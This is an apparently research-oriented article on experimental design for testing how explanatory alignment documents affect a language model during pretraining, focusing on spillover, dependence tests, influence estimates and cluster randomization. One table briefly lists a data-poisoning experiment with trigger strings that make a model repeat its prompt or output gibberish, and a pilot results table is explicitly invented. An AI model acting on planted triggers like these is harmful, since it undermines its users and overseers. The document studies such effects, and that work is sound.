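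The invented biographies are more useful, if the experimenter chooses carefully what to measure. They all follow the same template, which a model can learn from any of them, and some details are related because the researchers chose each person's university and birthplace to fit the person's nationality. The loss on a whole biography therefore partly reflects what the model learned from other biographies. But the researchers generated the birth dates, email addresses and identification codes at random, so recall of a code depends almost entirely on that person's own biography. The prompt also matters, because the models could produce the code from the preceding text of the biography but not from the person's name alone.

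Even with random assignment and little spillover, a single insertion may have too small an effect to measure easily. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a randomly chosen biography inserted once had a lower loss than a randomly chosen control about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This rose to 65 percent for four insertions, 90 percent for 16 and 100 percent for 64. Experiments on single exposures therefore need many canaries.

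### Book passages at production scale

A production-scale experiment of this kind was part of the training of Apertus, a pair of general-purpose open models from Switzerland with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers inserted groups of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into the training data, where each group appeared between 1 and 128 times. They left out another group as the control.

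The developers gave each model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one. They used Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the real continuation. In the larger model, the average was 0.178 for the control passages and 0.188 for passages inserted 128 times. Both are about what unrelated book passages would score.

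Goldfish Loss most likely explains the small difference in Apertus. This change to the training method leaves about 2 percent of tokens out of the loss so that the model can't learn a passage in full. In the earlier experiments of *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the standard way scored above 0.95 on most test passages after 128 exposures, while models trained with Goldfish Loss stayed below 0.4. Contaminated controls can't explain the difference, because they would have raised the control group's average well above the level for unrelated text.

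Copies elsewhere on the web affected some passages. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appeared repeatedly elsewhere in the training data. Goldfish Loss uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide which token to leave out. Different line breaks in a web copy therefore change which tokens are left out, so the model can learn from one copy what is missing from another.

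Leaving a famous passage out of the inserted set doesn't keep it out of training, so any such passage in the control group would be a contaminated control. Only 22 passages across all groups were strongly recalled, so this hardly affected the averages. It could matter much more in a model trained without Goldfish Loss, especially since near-copies also contribute to memorization.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to avoid most passages that also appear on the web. The experimenters first trained a model only on web data. They then divided each Gutenberg book into passages of 4,096 tokens and kept the one this model predicted worst, which it was unlikely to have seen. They also balanced the groups on this prediction score, so that the group averages were all about 36.9 and differed by less than 0.001. This method doesn't require invented text,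 but it selects unusual passages, so the results may not apply to typical ones.

### When artificial documents suit the question

In König and colleagues' terms, independent documents improve internal validity but put external validity at risk. Artificial texts can also affect a model differently from natural ones. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) examines canaries in models that generate synthetic text, where an auditor may see only the generated text. It was easy to find canaries that the model memorized, but harder to find ones that also influenced what it wrote. The researchers gave the canaries familiar openings, hoping the model would use them as starting points. A developer who measures behaviour has a similar difficulty, because training on a random string could greatly change the model's loss on that string without changing how it treats a user.

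A more basic problem is that alignment documents are supposed to teach principles that apply across topics, and an experiment on unrelated documents could miss that benefit. Suppose the developer replaces the 400 topics with 400 invented ports, each with an arbitrary rule for its clerks, and explains the rules of a randomly chosen half. The run might show that explaining a rule raises compliance with it by 2 percentage points. That estimate could be correct for the ports, because the developer made their rules unrelated. But if explaining every real alignment document would raise good conduct by 10 points, 8 of them through spillover, the experiment would miss most of the benefit.

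The invented rules might not be independent either. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the facts about each person were random, but rewriting the celebrities' biographies still improved recall of the facts about everyone else. Explaining half of the ports' rules could similarly teach the model to look for a reason behind any rule. Whether units are independent depends on the treatment as well as the text. Adding a biography mainly teaches the model facts about one person, while varying the biography's wording can change how the model stores facts in general.

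An intermediate experiment would use related documents about invented subjects. The training data for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes 60,000 canary documents, about 0.01 percent of the total, some set in fictional sciences. The researchers varied how many of these documents came with a reflection written by a language model, similar to the developer's explanations. They planned to study how the model takes up beliefs but did not pursue the experiments.

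An experimenter can decide whether artificial documents suit a question by imagining a person who reads all the treated documents and then takes the test for a control document. If the reading wouldn't help, artificial documents are probably a good choice. They suit questions about how many repetitions a model needs to memorize a text, how quickly it forgets a fact, or whether a change to the loss prevents it from reciting a book. Imagining a human reader can miss effects that occur only in models, such as the fall in WinoGrande scores, so an unmodified twin is still useful when training one is feasible.

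If the reading would help, as it probably would with explanations of good conduct, the developer has to experiment on the real documents and deal with the spillover between them.

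## Testing for spillover before the main run

A developer who has to experiment on real documents can learn something about the spillover between them before the main run. The method comes from *Train Once, Answer All*, in which Bordt and Pawelczyk wanted to fit ten experiments into one training run and needed to know whether the experiments would interfere with one another.

### Ten experiments in one run

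Retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens took 15 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters were also trained. Together the experiments modified 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8 percent of the data.

| Experiment | Change to the training data | Tokens modified |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Paraphrased texts about invented entities | 26 million |
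| Mathematical reasoning | Synthetic school mathematics problems | 180 million |
| Benchmark contamination | Answers to test questions | 106 million |
| Memorization patterns | Chats, many ending in unusual tokens | 246 million |
| Verbatim memorization | Removal of 1,000 memorized sequences | 1.1 billion |
| Watermarks | Random noise added to the numbers that represent tokens | 210 million |
| Poisoning | Trigger strings that make the model repeat its prompt or write gibberish | 235 million |
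| Forgetting curves | Whole batches swapped for fresh text | 19 million |
| News articles | Articles from a benchmark for unlearning | 152 million |
| Random replacement | Ordinary text swapped for similar text | 1.5 billion |

Many of the changes had large effects on their own outcomes. For example, a model trained without the mathematics problems solved 5.8 percent of new five-step problems, while the model trained with them solved 51.5 percent. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five led to the same qualitative conclusions.

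Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments hardly changed the rest of the model. On 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments had touched, the modified model scored 55.15 percent, and an unmodified model with the same starting parameters and data order scored 55.51 percent. But the experiments could still have affected each other's results without changing the average. For example, a text inserted for one experiment might contain a sequence that another had removed. The researchers foresaw this conflict and searched all the inserted data to prevent it, but they needed a test to find less visible ones.

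### The dependence test

Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are in the run. With ten experiments there are 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train. Their *continual pretraining dependence test* uses short runs instead:

1. Take a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training. They used OLMo 2 1B after 100,000 updates.
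2. Train it for another 100 updates, about 210 million tokens, and replace about 1 percent of those tokens with data from one experiment.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and subtract the values they have without any intervention.
4. Return to the same checkpoint and repeat this for every other experiment.
5. Do it once more with the data from all the experiments together.

The results form a matrix with one row for each experiment the model trained on and one column for each outcome. The diagonal entries are each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the rest are effects on other experiments' outcomes.

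To check that the test could find dependence, the researchers first tried it on ten benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Judging by their length, the ARC-Easy answers made up only about 0.15 percent of the tokens in that run, even with each repeated four times. Many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other.

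The ten experiments gave a very different matrix. The mathematics problems raised accuracy on the easiest problems by 45.4 points, but all effects between experiments were small and statistically insignificant. The researchers also found no evidence of dependence in a much later checkpoint or in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

The matrix covers only nine of the ten experiments because the test did not suit the one on verbatim memorization. That experiment required a model that had never been trained on certain sequences, and the checkpoint had already been trained on them many times. Leaving them out for another 100 updates would not have undone the earlier training. A developer whose treatment is deleting documents would have the same problem with any checkpoint already trained on those documents.

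This null result is about dependence *between* experiments, such as those on mathematics problems and watermarks. It doesn't show that the treated and untreated documents *within* an experiment don't affect each other. In the contamination experiment, the untouched questions came from the same benchmarks as the questions whose answers were in the training data, and no entry in the matrix measures the effect of one group on the other. The ARC result is the closer precedent for the developer with 20,000 documents about good conduct.

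### A pilot matrix for topics

The developer could adapt the test by using rows for topics that receive explanations and columns for topics that don't. This is a proposal, not an established method.

Suppose the developer picks five of the 400 topics, some alike and some not. Every pilot run starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same documents in the same order, and only the explanations differ. The baseline run has no explanations. The next five runs each add explanations to the documents on a different one of the five topics. A final run includes explanations only for 300 other topics, none of which resemble the five. After each run, the developer tests the model on all five topics and subtracts the baseline scores.

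One topic may be too small to have a measurable effect. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 50 on a topic make up about 0.02 percent of a 210-million-token run. Bordt and Pawelczyk generally saw no effect when they modified 0.001 percent of the tokens, and clear effects at 0.1 percent. The developer could reach 0.1 percent by including each document on the five topics four times in every run. The whole collection would then fill about a tenth of each run. Such a sudden change in the data could disturb the model, although it would disturb the baseline too.

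Each pilot run would take about 22 minutes on eight processors at Bordt and Pawelczyk's training speed, plus the time for testing. Their software, *Pretrain Experiments*, can insert texts at chosen positions in the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 checkpoints and evaluate the results.

Each entry in the invented results below is a change in percentage points. Suppose repeated baseline runs with different data orders vary by about 1 point.

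| Topics explained | Admitting mistakes | Admitting doubt | Declining to flatter | Protecting private data | Keeping confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting mistakes | 8.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Admitting doubt | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Declining to flatter | 2.2 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Protecting private data | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Keeping confidences | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
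| 300 dissimilar topics | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Explaining a topic raises its own score by about 8 points. That figure combines the direct effect with spillover among the topic's 50 documents, so it can't be used to measure either one alone. Explaining one of the three honesty topics raises the scores of the other two by 2 to 5 points, and the same is true between the two discretion topics. The effects between honesty and discretion topics are all smaller than the noise.

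Explaining 300 dissimilar topics together raises every score by about 1.5 points. If each topic contributes equally, a single topic adds 0.005 points, which no pilot could detect in a row of its own. Without the last row, the developer might therefore conclude that honesty and discretion topics don't affect each other.

With more topics, the developer can plot the entries for pairs of different topics against a measure of their similarity. If spillover is local, the points will be high for similar topics and fall to zero at some distance, and topics at least that far apart can safely go into different clusters. If the points level off above zero, part of the spillover is global. If they show no trend, the developer may have chosen the wrong measure of similarity, so a flat plot isn't evidence that spillover is absent.

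Common measures of similarity can predict spillover poorly. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned a model separately on each of 85 tasks and measured how much worse it then predicted each of about 140,000 documents from its original training data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, shared wording, the similarity of internal representations and the dot product of gradients all had correlations below 0.1 with the measured forgetting.

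The matrix itself was more useful. In a rank-1 matrix, each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, such as how disruptive a task is and how easily a document is forgotten. A rank-3 matrix is the sum of three of these. In the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, a rank-3 matrix accounted for more than 69 percent of the variation in forgetting. Jin and Ren could therefore measure a new task's effect on 30 documents and use the pattern from earlier tasks to predict its effect on the rest. This worked better than methods based on the texts' content.

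If spillover between topics has a similarly simple structure, the developer could run some of the rows and estimate the others. But newer models had more complicated patterns of forgetting, and forgetting after fine-tuning may not resemble spillover from explanations.

### What a null result is worth

A small entry is reassuring only if the pilot could have detected a larger one. To measure how much scores vary by chance, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model for 2,000 updates without intervention and tested it every 100 updates. In their checks of different amounts of data, a change counted as an effect only if it was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these 20 scores. For normally distributed scores, that gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so a real effect of three standard deviations would usually be missed.

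Such a strict rule prevents false alarms, but missing spillover is worse for a developer than a false alarm. It would be better to repeat the baseline and each row with several data orders and give a confidence interval for every entry. An entry of 0.3 points with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8 makes large spillover unlikely, whereas the same entry with an interval from −4 to 4.6 leaves large spillover in either direction possible.

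Even a precise pilot can miss effects that matter only in combination. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports an experiment in which 7,814 inserted documents, with most of their text from arXiv research papers, replaced only 0.135 percent of the tokens in mid-training. Papers that neither model had trained on were still about 4 percent more probable per token in the treated model than in AI2's untreated one (0.0421 nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities). Including a paper made it only about 2 percent more probable than its excluded partner (0.0232 nats), so the spillover was larger than the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

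If all the inserted documents contributed equally, each one raised the score of an untreated paper by about 0.000005 nats. A typical document's score differed by more than a thousand times that amount between two untreated runs with different data orders. A matrix with one inserted document per row would have shown only noise, which is the reason for including a row that treats many topics together.

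The pilot is also shorter than the main run. It is a proxy in König and colleagues' sense, and it can either overestimate or underestimate spillover. A pilot usually gives the model a concentrated dose and tests it immediately, before later training can weaken the effect. In the same arXiv study, the effect of including a document fell to 68 percent of its measured peak after another 1,000 to 2,000 updates and to 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. Spillover may fade at a different rate, but a short pilot could easily overestimate it.

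Bordt and Pawelczyk's results suggest the same. In the short test, training on answers to one benchmark raised the score on another by 6.2 points. In the full run, the training data contained answers to thousands of benchmark questions, some of them repeated 144 times, yet the model did no better than the unmodified one on the untouched questions. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark answers made up a smaller share of the training data in the full run, and the other experiments in that run could have lowered the score.

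A pilot can also be too short for spillover to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein's models, for example, showed emergent misalignment only after learning most of the coding task. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) reports that influence between texts can change sign during training. Ideally the developer would repeat the matrix at several checkpoints, with the learning rate that the main run will use when it reaches the documents. The learning rate matters because in the arXiv study the peak effect was about four times as large for documents inserted early, when the learning rate was high, as for those inserted near the end.

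If the main run is very large, the developer will probably have to pilot on a smaller model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) that small models can often be used to predict which training data works best for larger ones. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. The ranking of the datasets was generally similar for the largest model and for one trained with 175 times less compute. With 370 times less compute, the agreement was weaker on two of the six tests. But their largest model had only 760 million parameters, and they compared whole datasets rather than the effects of one topic on another.

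The size of an effect is less likely than the ranking to carry over to a larger model. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's test, the mathematics problems raised accuracy by 45.4 points in the smallest model, 18.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6 points in the 13-billion-parameter model, because the larger models could already solve most of the easy problems. Spillover could shrink for the same reason. It could also grow if the larger model can learn the general principle behind an explanation and the smaller one can't.

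### Influence estimates as a cheaper screen

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the developer could run a row for each of the 400 topics in about six days on one machine. For a much larger model this would be too expensive, and the developer would have to choose which rows to run. *Influence functions* estimate the effects without any new training. They start from the gradient dot product and add a correction for how the loss curves around the model's current parameters:

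influence of document i on outcome j ≈ gⱼ · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes this curvature. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. For the developer's treatment, gᵢ should again be the difference between the document's gradients with and without its explanation.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these estimates in *Under the Influence* by training small models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They then checked whether the texts with the highest influence scores contained that pattern or fact. On average the texts were relevant, but they didn't always contain it. This is a drawback for someone tracing the source of a fact, but it may matter less for someone looking for spillover, who also wants to find texts that help indirectly.

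Collections with many documents on the same topic are a harder case. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts and measured what share of the documents stating a fact ranked at the top for a question about it. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, that share fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent for a method called TRAK, and from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC. The developer also has 50 documents per topic.

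Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, because only a few tokens in each document stated the fact. The usual loss made this worse by giving almost no weight to tokens that the model already predicted confidently. When they used a loss that didn't discount those tokens and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents. But training itself uses the usual loss, so the corrected scores may be more useful for finding where a model learned something than for predicting what the next documents will change.

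How well the scores work also depends on the treatment. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to pick 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples for each of four models, to find those that most affected whether the model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to encourage or discourage declining had strong effects, larger than rewriting random examples did. This is encouraging for a developer who rewrites documents, but adding an explanation is a much milder change than replacing an answer. Luo and colleagues also warn that the scores predict which examples are worth rewriting, but not the effect of rewriting them.

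Influence scores are weakest at estimating the combined effect of thousands of documents, which is what the developer most needs. The usual estimate for a group adds up its members' individual influences. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) derives a term that this sum leaves out, which depends on how the documents' effects combine. That term includes a contribution from every pair of documents, and 10,000 explained documents form about 50 million pairs. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) points out a second problem, that the standard estimate reduces a group to the average of its members' effects. A topic whose documents have opposing effects could therefore look harmless.

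Checking the scores by retraining can take more compute than the pilot they were supposed to replace. This check took about 5,700 processor-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar. Bordt and Pawelczyk's entire training run on 210 billion tokens took about 2,900.

The developer can still use influence scores to decide which rows of the matrix to run first, as long as they don't treat a low score as proof that two topics are independent. They should run some randomly chosen topics along with the high-scoring ones. If pairs with low scores show as much spillover as pairs with high scores, the scores can't be used to predict spillover for the untested topics.

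## Grouping similar documents and randomizing the groups

The developer can contain local spillover by randomizing clusters of similar documents, so that either every document in a cluster has an explanation or none does. In a cluster of 50 documents about admitting mistakes, a control document then shares its topic with 49 other unexplained documents. If the documents were randomized individually, about 25 of those 49 would have explanations.

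Suppose each of the 400 topics is a cluster and the developer explains a random 200 of them. In the linear model, the treated share of a document's own cluster is then 1 for explained documents and 0 for control documents. The treated share of the whole collection is about one half for both:

treated average = a + d + s(1 − λ) + sλ/2

control average = a + sλ/2

difference = d + s(1 − λ)

With the running example's values (d = 2, s = 8 and λ = 0.25), the difference is 8 points. The true total effect is 10, and randomizing single documents gave an estimate of 2. The difference is sλ = 2 points below the true effect because of leakage, the part of the spillover that crosses from one cluster to another.

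### Where the method comes from

The form of cluster randomization that suits documents comes from experiments on social networks, where a user's response to a new feature may depend on whether friends have it too. In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) call a user "network exposed" to a treatment if the user responds as if everyone had received it. One condition for this is that the user and all of the user's friends receive the treatment. If treatment is assigned by a coin flip for each user, someone with ten friends has a one in 2,048 chance of meeting this condition. If it is assigned by one flip per cluster, and the user and all ten friends belong to two clusters, the chance is one in four.

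Ugander and colleagues estimate the total effect from exposed users only, weighting each user by the inverse of the probability of exposure. Without the weights, users whose friends are spread over many clusters would count too little. The estimate is unbiased if the exposure condition is correct. A looser condition, such as requiring only that most friends have the feature, introduces some bias, which they say may be worth accepting for a less noisy estimate.

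They also calculated the best cluster size for a ring network in which everyone has one friend on each side. The variance of the estimate was lowest with clusters of three (a user plus two friends), where it was about a third lower than with individual coin flips. In simulated rings where people had more friends, the best cluster size grew roughly in proportion to the number of friends. Clusters smaller than a neighbourhood rarely expose anyone fully, and larger ones reduce the number of coin flips without exposing many more people.

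All the documents in a run train the same parameters, so each one can affect every other, and no document in a half-treated run is fully exposed to either condition. The developer therefore has to accept clusters that contain only most of the spillover. Documents also come with no record of which others they affect, so the developer has to work out which ones belong together.

### Tying near-duplicates together

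The first step is to group near-copies, because treating a document but not its near-copy can be enough to ruin a comparison, as happened with the questions with missing words in the Hubble models. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for removing near-duplicates that an experimenter can use to group them instead. The method first uses MinHash to quickly estimate what share of the distinct five-token sequences in two documents occur in both. For pairs with a high share, it divides the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from 1 to get the edit similarity. It links pairs that score above 0.8 and treats every connected set of documents as one group.

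Lee and colleagues found that 3 percent of the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, were near-duplicates, as were 14 percent of those in a collection of news articles. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but one contained 250,933 documents.

The settings suit deduplication better than an experiment. According to their formula, MinHash flags 99 percent of pairs that share 80 percent of their five-token sequences, 30 percent of pairs that share 70 percent, and almost none that share half. Replacing 10 of a text's 100 tokens at random leaves the copy and the original sharing only about 40 percent of their sequences, so MinHash would almost always miss the pair. Yet in tests by Shilov and colleagues, such a copy had more than half the effect of an exact one. A shortcut like MinHash is necessary for billions of documents, but the developer's 20,000 documents form only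 about 200 million pairs, so the developer can calculate the edit similarity of every pair and use a threshold lower than 0.8.

If document A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C have little in common. A lower similarity threshold makes such chains more likely, and in a collection written from a few templates, they could join hundreds of documents. The developer should inspect the largest groups and, if a template caused the grouping, rewrite the documents or remove the template text before comparing them.

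### Choosing a measure of similarity

Documents can affect each other without being copies, so the developer also needs a broader measure of similarity. The easiest to use is a document's source, such as its web domain, which is usually already recorded. Pages from the same site often share a template, an author or a house style. But grouping documents by source creates too many small groups and separates similar documents. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each in a sample of 200 billion tokens, and 14.7 million domains with fewer. Any popular topic is spread across many domains, and the same news article often appears on several sites. If the experimenter randomized domains, much of the spillover would cross from treated sites to control sites.

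Field experiments that group people by village have the same problem. *Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) examined the social network from an experiment on crop insurance in rural China and found that about half of people's ties were outside their own village, while about 99 percent were within the larger region.

Topic labels group documents by subject, whatever their source. Wettig and colleagues defined 24 topics, such as science and technology, and 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. They had a large language model label a sample of web pages, trained two small classifiers to imitate it, and used these to label the whole 200-billion-token dataset. Topic and format were nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (knowing one gives no information about the other) to 1 (knowing one is enough to identify the other).

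Grouping documents by topic leaves almost every format in every cluster. This matters if the treatment's effect spreads between documents that share a format or task, as the effect of bad advice did in the experiments by Askin and colleagues. An experimenter can group by topic and format together, which gives 576 combinations, but cooking tutorials and accounting tutorials would still be in different clusters.

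Twenty-four topics are also too few for most experiments. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from Essential AI, has finer labels for 23.6 billion documents. Its subject codes have three nested levels, such as science, mathematics and algebra, so an experimenter can choose how broad to make each cluster. It also labels each page's type, the depth of its reasoning and the education its readers need.

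Other labels can help identify traits that a topic label misses. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to record 18 properties of a document, including its audience, its commercial bias and how much reasoning it contains. Their largest model processes 27 documents a second on one processor, so it could label the developer's collection in about 12 minutes. Before randomizing, the developer could use these labels to check whether some "unexplained" documents already contain a lot of reasoning.

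Grouping documents by text embedding doesn't require categories defined in advance, but the resulting groups largely reproduce the topic labels. When Wettig and colleagues sorted the same pages into 24 clusters by embedding, the clusters' overlap score was 0.46 with topics and only 0.13 with formats. Using 576 clusters hardly changed this. Embeddings are therefore a poor safeguard against spillover between documents that differ in subject but give the model the same task.

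Gradients and pilot runs come closest to measuring spillover directly, but they take a lot of compute and their results are noisy. A pilot can also cover only some pairs of topics. The developer could start with the 400 known topics and use the pilot to decide which ones to group together. Judging by the invented pilot results, the three honesty topics belong in one cluster and the two discretion topics in another.

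### Forming clusters and checking their borders

Leung (2023), in *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference*, recommends forming clusters with the k-medoids algorithm. The experimenter chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm picks k documents as centres and assigns every other document to the nearest one. It then swaps centres for other documents, one at a time, as long as each swap lowers the total distance between documents and their centres. Leung proves that, if units are spread fairly evenly, these clusters are compact and similar in size. Compact clusters have fewer documents near a border, where leakage is worst.

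The experimenter should then check how much similarity crosses the borders. Let wᵢⱼ be the similarity of documents i and j, with larger values meaning more expected spillover. The crossing share of document i is

(sum of wᵢⱼ over documents outside i's cluster) ÷ (sum of wᵢⱼ over all other documents)

Viviano and colleagues prove that if spillover comes only from a unit's listed neighbours, the worst possible bias is the size of the largest spillover multiplied by the average crossing share. In the linear model, this product is sλ, so the average crossing share estimates λ.

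The estimate is only as accurate as the similarity scores. Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.6 with each of the 49 others on its topic and 0.01 with each of the other 19,950. These scores add up to about 29 within the topic and about 200 outside it, so 87 percent of the document's total similarity is with documents on other topics. If the developer sets every score below 0.05 to zero, that share falls to zero. The developer can't tell from the texts which figure is right, but can tell from the pilot's row with 300 dissimilar topics.

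Imperfect clusters can still reduce bias. In Brennan and colleagues' model of recommender tests, clustering removes the bias from links inside clusters, even if the experimenter knows the links only roughly, but leaves the bias from links between clusters. In their simulations, clustering reduced the bias but was the least effective of three designs. The other two gave each algorithm its own data, which isn't possible within a single run.

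### Assigning the clusters

It's usually better to sort the 400 topics into strata, which are groups with similar expected scores, and treat a random half of each stratum. Picking 200 topics at random from the full set could put most of the easy topics in one group by chance. The pilot's baseline run provides the expected scores. If one stratum contains the 20 topics on which the model already behaves best, the developer explains 10 of them, so the treated and untreated groups get 10 each.

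The strata should be based on scores rather than content, because pairing similar topics causes the same problem as pairing similar documents. If all the leakage came from a topic's partner, the estimate would fall from 8 points to 6. Topics similar enough to affect each other should be in the same cluster.

The test prompts also need to be assigned to clusters. A prompt written for a document about admitting mistakes might describe a model that has revealed a user's private data, so it partly tests the privacy topic too. If the privacy documents have explanations and the document about mistakes is a control without one, the control outcome is contaminated. Unplanned overlap between training and test texts is common. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6 percent of the documents in C4's validation set, which researchers hold back for testing, had a near-duplicate in the training set. The figure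 for the news collection was 14 percent.

The developer should compare each prompt with the documents in every cluster and replace any prompt that fits another cluster as well as its own. This has to happen before the clusters are randomly assigned, so that the results can't influence which prompts are used. The prompts should also be based on the documents without their explanations. Otherwise, they may test whether the model has memorized an explanation's wording.

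### What clusters cost in precision

Randomizing 400 topics gives a noisier estimate than randomizing 20,000 documents. Suppose the developer can run only one or two test prompts per document, so outcomes have a standard deviation, σ, of 40 points instead of the 20 assumed earlier. Documents on the same topic also tend to have similar outcomes, because some conduct is easier to learn. The within-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is 0 if outcomes within a topic are no more alike than outcomes across topics, and 1 if all documents on the same topic have the same outcome. Suppose ρ is 0.1.

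If there are n documents in equal clusters of m and the developer treats half of the clusters, the standard error of the difference is approximately

standard error = (2σ/√n) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the standard error for documents randomized one at a time, which is 0.57 points. The second is the penalty for clustering, which is the square root of 5.9, or about 2.4, with 50 documents per topic. This raises the standard error to 1.37 points, so the 20,000 documents provide about as much information as 3,400 independent ones.

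Statisticians weigh bias against noise using the root mean squared error, the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. The table also includes a third design, in which the developer combines related topics in groups of ten to form 40 clusters of 500 documents each. In this design, λ falls to 0.05 because most of the leakage between topics stays inside a cluster.

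| Unit of assignment | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 single documents | 2.0 | −8.0 | 0.57 | 8.0 |
| 400 topics | 8.0 | −2.0 | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| 40 groups of ten topics | 9.6 | −0.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Randomizing topics is the best of the three options. With groups of ten topics, the estimate is right on average, but a single experiment could easily produce an estimate of 3 or 16 points. This comparison assumes that the correlation stays at 0.1 in these larger clusters. It would probably be lower, because documents on different topics are less alike. If it fell below about 0.03, the larger clusters would be the better choice. The developer can estimate the correlation from the baseline scores before choosing what to randomize.

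The standard error has to account for the clusters. Analysing the 20,000 outcomes as if they were independent would give a standard error of 0.57 instead of 1.37. A safe method is to average the outcomes in each cluster and then compare the 200 treated averages with the 200 control averages.

Even the correct confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Leakage moves the interval's centre from 10 to 8, so a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 2.7 points would contain the total effect in only about 69 percent of experiments. Leung describes intervals that also allow for the largest plausible bias, as do Viviano and colleagues. If the developer is confident that leakage can only lower the estimate, and by at most 2 points, an estimate of 8 gives an interval from 5.3 to 12.7.

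The formula assumes clusters of equal size. If sizes differ, m becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, so one huge cluster can account for most of it. Suppose a chain of near-duplicates joined 5,000 of the documents into one cluster, and the other 15,000 stayed in clusters of 50. The standard error would rise to about 6.4 points, because the result would depend heavily on which group the large cluster joined. It would be better to break the chain or leave those documents out of the experiment.

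### The limit on independent clusters

Adding documents to the same 400 topics would hardly make the estimate more precise. With these figures, the standard deviation between topics is about 12.6 points, which alone produces a standard error of 1.26. More documents per topic or more prompts per document would lower the standard error from 1.37 towards 1.26, but not below it.

Stratifying can go further. If the baseline scores explain half of the variation between topics, the standard error falls to about 1.04.

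Otherwise the developer needs more topics. Getting back to 0.57 points would take about 2,360 topics of 50 documents each, and there may not be that many distinct kinds of good conduct. Topics also become more alike as their number grows, so more of the spillover occurs between them.

The limit is most severe when the effect spreads between documents that share a task, because the collection may contain only a few tasks. With six clusters, three of them treated, there are only 20 possible assignments. Even if the explanations had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three best-scoring clusters were the treated ones, and adding more documents to the clusters would not reduce that chance.

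### Choosing the number of clusters

Leung's *Rate-Optimal Cluster-Randomized Designs for Spatial Interference* (2021) showed that when spillover fades gradually with distance, large clusters are necessary to reduce the bias, but they increase the variance. Leung uses this trade-off to set the number of clusters on a map. The cautious version of his rule assumes that the effect of a treatment falls to less than a quarter whenever the distance doubles. The experimenter picks a unit of length for which this seems plausible, measures the area in squares of that unit, and raises the result to the power of two-thirds to get the number of clusters.

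Leung applies the rule to a trial in an Indian slum measuring 1.2 by 0.7 kilometres, where the researchers used 80 clusters. The rule gives 78 clusters with a unit of 35 metres and 19 with a unit of 100 metres. The number of clusters therefore depends heavily on how far the experimenter believes spillover reaches.

The formula probably can't be used for documents, because it requires spillover to fade faster than the number of neighbours grows with distance. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, the number of neighbours can grow extremely fast, and global spillover doesn't fade at all. The right number of clusters still depends on how quickly spillover fades, and the developer can estimate that rate from the pilot's plot of spillover against similarity.

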